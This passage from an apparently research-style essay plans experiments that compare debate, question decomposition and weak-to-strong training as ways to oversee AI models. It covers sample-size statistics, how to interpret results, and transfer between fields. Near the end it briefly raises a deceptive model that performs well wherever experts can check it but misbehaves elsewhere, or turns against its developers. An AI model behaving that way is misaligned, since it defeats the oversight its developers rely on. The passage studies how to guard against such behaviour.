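The ranking of the arms could also reverse as the budget grows, so the experiment should use at least two budgets. It should include a mixed arm, in which the model trains on thousands of unaided labels and then on a few hundred from debate. Mallen and Belrose found that larger models needed fewer labels, so label quality mattered more. If the strong model in the experiment is small, the result might therefore favour unaided labels too much.

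Every arm first labels the same 1,000 reports, so that researchers can separate the quality of the labels from their quantity. For each arm, they measure the accuracy of these labels and train one copy of the model on them alone. Arms with time left then label more reports, and researchers train a second copy on all of that arm's labels. If debate wins only when every arm has the same number of labels, its labels are better but not worth the extra time.

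### How many judgements are enough?

Suppose researchers want to tell whether one arm's labels are 75% accurate and another's 65%. They use a two-sided 5% test, which would wrongly report a difference 5% of the time if there were none. They also want 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it is real. Rutterford, Copas and Eldridge (2015), in *Methods for sample size determination in cluster randomized trials*, give the standard formula. With *n* independent judgements in each arm,

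*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.75 × 0.25 + 0.65 × 0.35) ÷ (0.75 − 0.65)² ≈ 325

The 1.96 comes from the 5% significance level and the 0.84 from the 80% power. Hickey, Grant and colleagues (2018) use a slightly different formula in *Statistical primer* that gives 329. They also point out that halving the difference roughly quadruples the required sample. Distinguishing 75% from 70% would take about 1,250 judgements per arm.

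These figures assume that no judge answers more than one question. Answers from one person tend to resemble each other, since a careful reader does well on most reports and a careless one badly on most. If each judge answers *m* questions, the sample has to grow by a factor called the design effect:

design effect = 1 + (*m* − 1) × ρ

Here ρ is the correlation between answers from the same judge, not the ρ that measures how fragile an argument is. *Cluster-randomized Studies in Educational Research* reports that most such correlations in practice lie between 0 and 0.20.

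| Answers per judge | Correlation | Judgements per arm | Judges per arm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (not relevant) | 325 | 325 |
| 5 | 0.05 | 390 | 78 |
| 20 | 0.05 | 635 | 32 |
| 20 | 0.20 | 1,560 | 78 |

In the part-by-part arms, the verdict of a whole tree counts as one judgement, so 325 verdicts take 3,900 node judgements if each tree has 12 nodes. Someone who misunderstands dropouts and judges the dropout node in 50 trees could spoil many of those verdicts, so researchers should spread each judge's work across different kinds of node.

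Questions can be clustered as well, so ten judgements of each of 33 reports are not equivalent to one judgement of each of 330. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) has the same problem because it uses several wordings of each question, and handles it by resampling whole questions when estimating uncertainty. It also cites a finding that the standard errors in typical evaluations of language models are 40% to 60% too small. If standard errors are that far off, a reported margin of 3 points should be between 5 and 7.5 points.

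Using the same reports in every arm can further reduce the number of reports needed. Suppose two arms give different answers on only 20% of reports, made up of 15% where the better arm is right and 5% where the worse arm is right. The difference in accuracy is still 10 points, but a test that compares the arms report by report would need only about 155 reports, ignoring any clustering by judge.

Extra comparisons increase the number of judgements needed. Five arms make ten pairs, and testing them all is likely to produce a few differences by chance. *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing evaluations, corrects for this with Holm's procedure, which lowers the significance threshold for the most significant of ten comparisons from 5% to 0.5%. Detecting a 10-point difference at that threshold takes about 550 independent judgements per arm. Naming two or three main comparisons in advance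 reduces the number needed.

To show that a trained model matches the experts, researchers should decide in advance how large a shortfall they would tolerate, then test whether the model's shortfall is within that limit. Failing to find a difference is not enough, because a small experiment can miss a real one. If the model and the experts are both right 85% of the time, showing with 80% power that the model is at most 5 percentage points worse takes about 800 answers from each. Researchers should also train several copies of the model on each set of labels, because training runs can differ by chance however many questions each copy answers. Training on random halves of the unaided labels would show how large a difference can arise by chance.

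### Reading the results

All the figures in the next table are invented. In this example, unaided non-experts are right about 60% of the time, the strong model 75% when asked directly, and experts 90%.

| Result (invented figures) | What it favours | Best rival explanation | Extra arm to test it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Part-by-part and debate labels are 85% accurate, and part-by-part labels stay at 82% with dishonest authors. The model trained on unaided labels reaches 72%. | Debate and amplification | The questions were easy | Unaided people with as much time per report, and harder reports |
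| No protocol's labels exceed 64%. The model trained on unaided labels reaches 88%. | Weak-to-strong training | The model knew the answers from pretraining | Questions settled after the model's knowledge cutoff |
| 99% of leaves are right, but only 65% of final answers are. | Better recombination, before choosing an approach | The tree lacks an important question | Experts recombine the same answers |
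| Part-by-part labels are 84% accurate with full context and 63% with limited context. Debate labels are 84% accurate. | Debate over amplification | The limited-context judges received poor notes | Better notes of the same length |
| Every protocol's labels are 75% accurate, the same as accepting the model's answer every time. | Neither | Judges caught mistakes but rejected as many right answers | Equal numbers of right and wrong model answers |

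The first result should also show up in training, with the copies trained on debate or part-by-part labels beating the copy trained on unaided labels at a realistic budget. If the labels are much better but the trained model isn't, the remaining mistakes may follow a pattern that the model can learn. Researchers can test this by randomly reversing enough of the expert labels to bring their accuracy down to 85%. If a model trained on those labels does clearly better than one trained on the debate labels, the kind of mistakes in the debate labels is part of the problem.

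Any gain from splitting a question could plausibly come from the extra time people spend on it. A tree with full context takes people an hour in total, while an unaided answer takes ten minutes. If unaided people reach 80% when given an hour for each report, most of the 25-point gain came from reading carefully. Researchers should also check whether the gain survives on the reports that took experts longest, since those are likely to contain more considerations that depend on one another.

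In the third result, wrong leaves can't be the main cause of the errors. If each tree has eight leaves and 1% of leaves are wrong, at most 8% of trees contain a wrong leaf, yet 35% of the final answers are wrong. Researchers can give experts the same answers that the people at the top received, without the report. If the experts reach 88%, the non-experts need help combining answers. If the experts also reach only 65%, the answers lacked the necessary information, and the tree needs different questions.

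The fourth result favours debate because a debate judge can consult the source on the one point in dispute, whereas a large tree of subquestions saves no work if everyone has to read the whole source. But debate loses some of this advantage when nobody can read the whole source. If the source were a million lines of code, the judge would also depend on extracts, and the full-context result would no longer apply.

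In the last result, judges may be catching some of the model's errors even though they score the same as complete deference. Suppose the model is right 75% of the time, and judges correct 40% of its wrong answers but also reject 13% of its right ones. Their labels are then right 0.75 × 87% + 0.25 × 40% ≈ 75% of the time. On a set where the model is right exactly half the time, deference would score 50% and these judges about 64%. Their ability to check answers would be worth developing, although the current method gains nothing from it. The other deference arms can show whether the model's stated verdict is holding the judges back.

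### Did the model already know?

The second result, in which weak-to-strong training succeeds and the protocols fail, has two rival explanations, one for the model's success and one for the protocols' failure.

It is a problem if the model had read experts' published verdicts on these particular trials, because nobody will have published verdicts on new work. The model can already have learned how to judge trials in general, since weak-to-strong training is supposed to draw out what *The Mechanism of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) calls latent knowledge.

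The labels sometimes contribute little. Mallen and Belrose found that GPT-4o-mini reached 92% accuracy on MMLU exam questions with only about ten training examples. Ten examples can't teach a model medicine and law, so the knowledge must have come from earlier training. Mallen and Belrose add that features of OpenAI's training service, or the model's earlier training on similar tasks, may have made this result unusually easy to get.

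An arm with only ten unaided labels would measure this effect. If the model trained on those ten also reaches 88%, the other 5,990 labels added little. A stronger test uses trials whose claims were confirmed or overturned by larger trials after the model's knowledge cutoff. If the trained model's accuracy falls from 88% to 70% on those while other experts who don't know the outcome stay near 90%, memory probably explains much of its earlier success. The new set of trials has to be about as difficult as the original set, or the test couldn't separate the effect of memory from that of difficulty.

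*Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* offers an easier way to divide the questions. It trains a classifier, using only a set of science questions, to predict whether the strong model can already answer a question. The classifier's predictions carried over to some extent to reading comprehension, common sense and school mathematics. Researchers could use such a classifier to test whether weak-to-strong training helps only on questions that the model could probably answer beforehand. However, the classifier doesn't distinguish between answers the model has memorised and answers it can work out.

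Pretraining can also make debate look better than it is. A debater that has memorised the published verdict can look for arguments to fit it, so every arm should get the questions from after the training cutoff.

The protocols may also produce poor labels because the model chose a poor tree, and one failed decomposition is weak evidence that no good one exists. Experts could write new trees for a sample of the reports, and non-experts would judge those reports as before. If the labels improve from 64% to 80%, the verdicts do break into checkable parts and the model chose the wrong ones. This arm's score doesn't count as a success for oversight, because real overseers wouldn't have experts to write their trees.

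Debate doesn't need anyone to write a whole tree, so its labels can fail for a different reason. If expert trees help but debate stays at 64%, the debaters may not be finding the points that matter. Experts could check whether the debaters raised those points in the debates that judges decided wrongly. If they did, the judges failed to recognise a good argument, and better debaters alone wouldn't fix that.

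### When both approaches work

The experiment may not produce a clear winner. If, for example, debate labels were 86% accurate and a model trained on unaided labels reached 88%, the choice would depend on how much labour and computing each method needs and how it performs under attempted deception.

*Combining weak-to-strong generalization with scalable oversight*, an essay by a member of the OpenAI team behind the first weak-to-strong experiments, argues that either approach could be enough if it worked perfectly, but that developers will probably use both. It suggests several ways to combine them. People could judge some debates, and a strong model could learn from their verdicts how to judge new debates. A model trained by weak-to-strong methods could supervise the leaves of a decomposition tree. Developers could also train a model with one approach and evaluate it with the other.

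Using one approach to check the other is more useful if they make different mistakes. Suppose each is right on 88% of yes-or-no questions. If their mistakes are independent, they agree on 79% of questions and are right on 98% of those. Experts could spend their time on the other 21%. But if both inherit the same misconception from the non-experts, they will agree on wrong answers more often, and their agreement will be much weaker evidence that an answer is right. The combined experiment can measure this overlap because all its methods answer the same questions.

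### From one field to another

A clear result on clinical trials might not hold for legal contracts or AI safety research, because results for both weak-to-strong training and debate have varied by task. Simple weak-to-strong training often recovered more than half of the gap on language questions, but only about a tenth on predicting which chat replies people preferred. In the earlier study by Kenton and colleagues, debate's advantage over unaided judging mostly disappeared on tasks with no hidden article.

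Testing debate in only a few fields limits the conclusion, even if each field has thousands of questions. Suppose debate succeeds in all five fields where researchers try it. If it worked in only 55% of fields, it would still succeed in all five about 5% of the time (0.55⁵ ≈ 0.05). Five successes therefore show, with 95% confidence, only that debate works in more than about 55% of fields. This also assumes that researchers picked the fields at random, but they are more likely to pick ones with convenient answers.

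It would be more useful to find out which features of a field predict success. Researchers could measure how many failures it takes to overturn a typical verdict, how widely the relevant context is scattered, how often experts agree, and what share of disputes a quotation can settle. They could then predict the result in a new field before running the experiment. A few correct predictions in quite different fields would justify more confidence than a long list of successes in similar ones.

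The fields also need to require different abilities from a judge. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) argues that real oversight involves reading long documents, checking facts, applying specialist knowledge and catching deception, and criticises the reliance on a single type of task. Debate might help with the first two but not the others, and averaging the results across all fields would hide this difference.

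Ansh is fairly optimistic about transfer between fields. People can evaluate work in some fields more easily than in others, but this may have little to do with how hard the fields are. For instance, designing secure cryptographic protocols may be as difficult as AI safety research, and people may have made more progress on it because they have put in more work. Developers could then train a model under good supervision in a hard but well-understood field, and hope that what it learns carries over to a neighbouring one. Ansh thinks this is probably easier than transfer from easy questions to hard ones, but suspects that transfer between very different fields, such as cryptography and the ethics of population size, is harder.

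Fields that seem close may still differ in how their expert judgements divide into parts. A proof that a protocol is secure usually fails if a single step is wrong, and a specialist can point to that step. The case for an AI system's safety may rest on the kind of overlapping studies that worry Bowkis and colleagues, and success in checking cryptographic proofs would provide little evidence about how to combine such studies. Knowledge might still transfer well between the two fields, which would help weak-to-strong training, even if the method of checking did not.

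The experts' verdicts may also be less reliable in the new field. Bowkis and colleagues contrast physics, where experiments expose mistakes fairly quickly, with psychology, where firm tests are harder to find. When feedback is poor, experts can agree and still be wrong, so a method that matches their verdicts may have learned their shared mistake. For Kenton and colleagues, the most critical open question about their debate training on mathematics is whether it transfers to other tasks. They warn that a model judge may find it much harder to tell persuasive arguments from sound ones when a task has no objectively correct answer.

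### Beyond what experts can score

Even success in many fields wouldn't show whether debate and amplification work when no expert can judge the answer. A more capable model's argument might rest on a concept that nobody has, or contain a flaw that nobody can find, as with obfuscated arguments. Splitting the question would then leave at least one subquestion that no available judge could answer.

Weak-to-strong training has a similar limit. A model that matches experts after training on non-experts' labels may have drawn on expert writing in its pretraining data, and no such writing exists for questions beyond expert ability.

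A model might also behave differently once it recognises that nobody can check its answers. Ansh points out that a deceptive model could do well in every field that experts can score but cause problems elsewhere. The OpenAI essay calls reliance on untested generalisation a "leap of faith" and says this would be a natural moment for a very capable model to turn against its developers. Its author would rather use weak-to-strong training as an extra check than depend on it like that.

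Researchers can measure how well each method works as the gap between the judges and the model widens. They could use the same reports and the same strong model with three groups of judges: trainee statisticians, university students from other subjects, and school pupils. If debate recovers 80% of the gap with all three groups, that is more encouraging than if its recovery falls from 80% to 30% as the judges become less expert. Researchers could also widen the gap by keeping the same judges and using stronger models. But a steady trend within the range that experts can score may not continue beyond it, particularly if failures there have a new cause.

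Tests could go beyond what experts can currently judge by using questions that get reliable answers only later, such as unsettled medical claims or open mathematical problems. But these questions would tend to come from fields where real-world outcomes or computation eventually give a clear answer, so the results might not apply to judgements that can never be settled.
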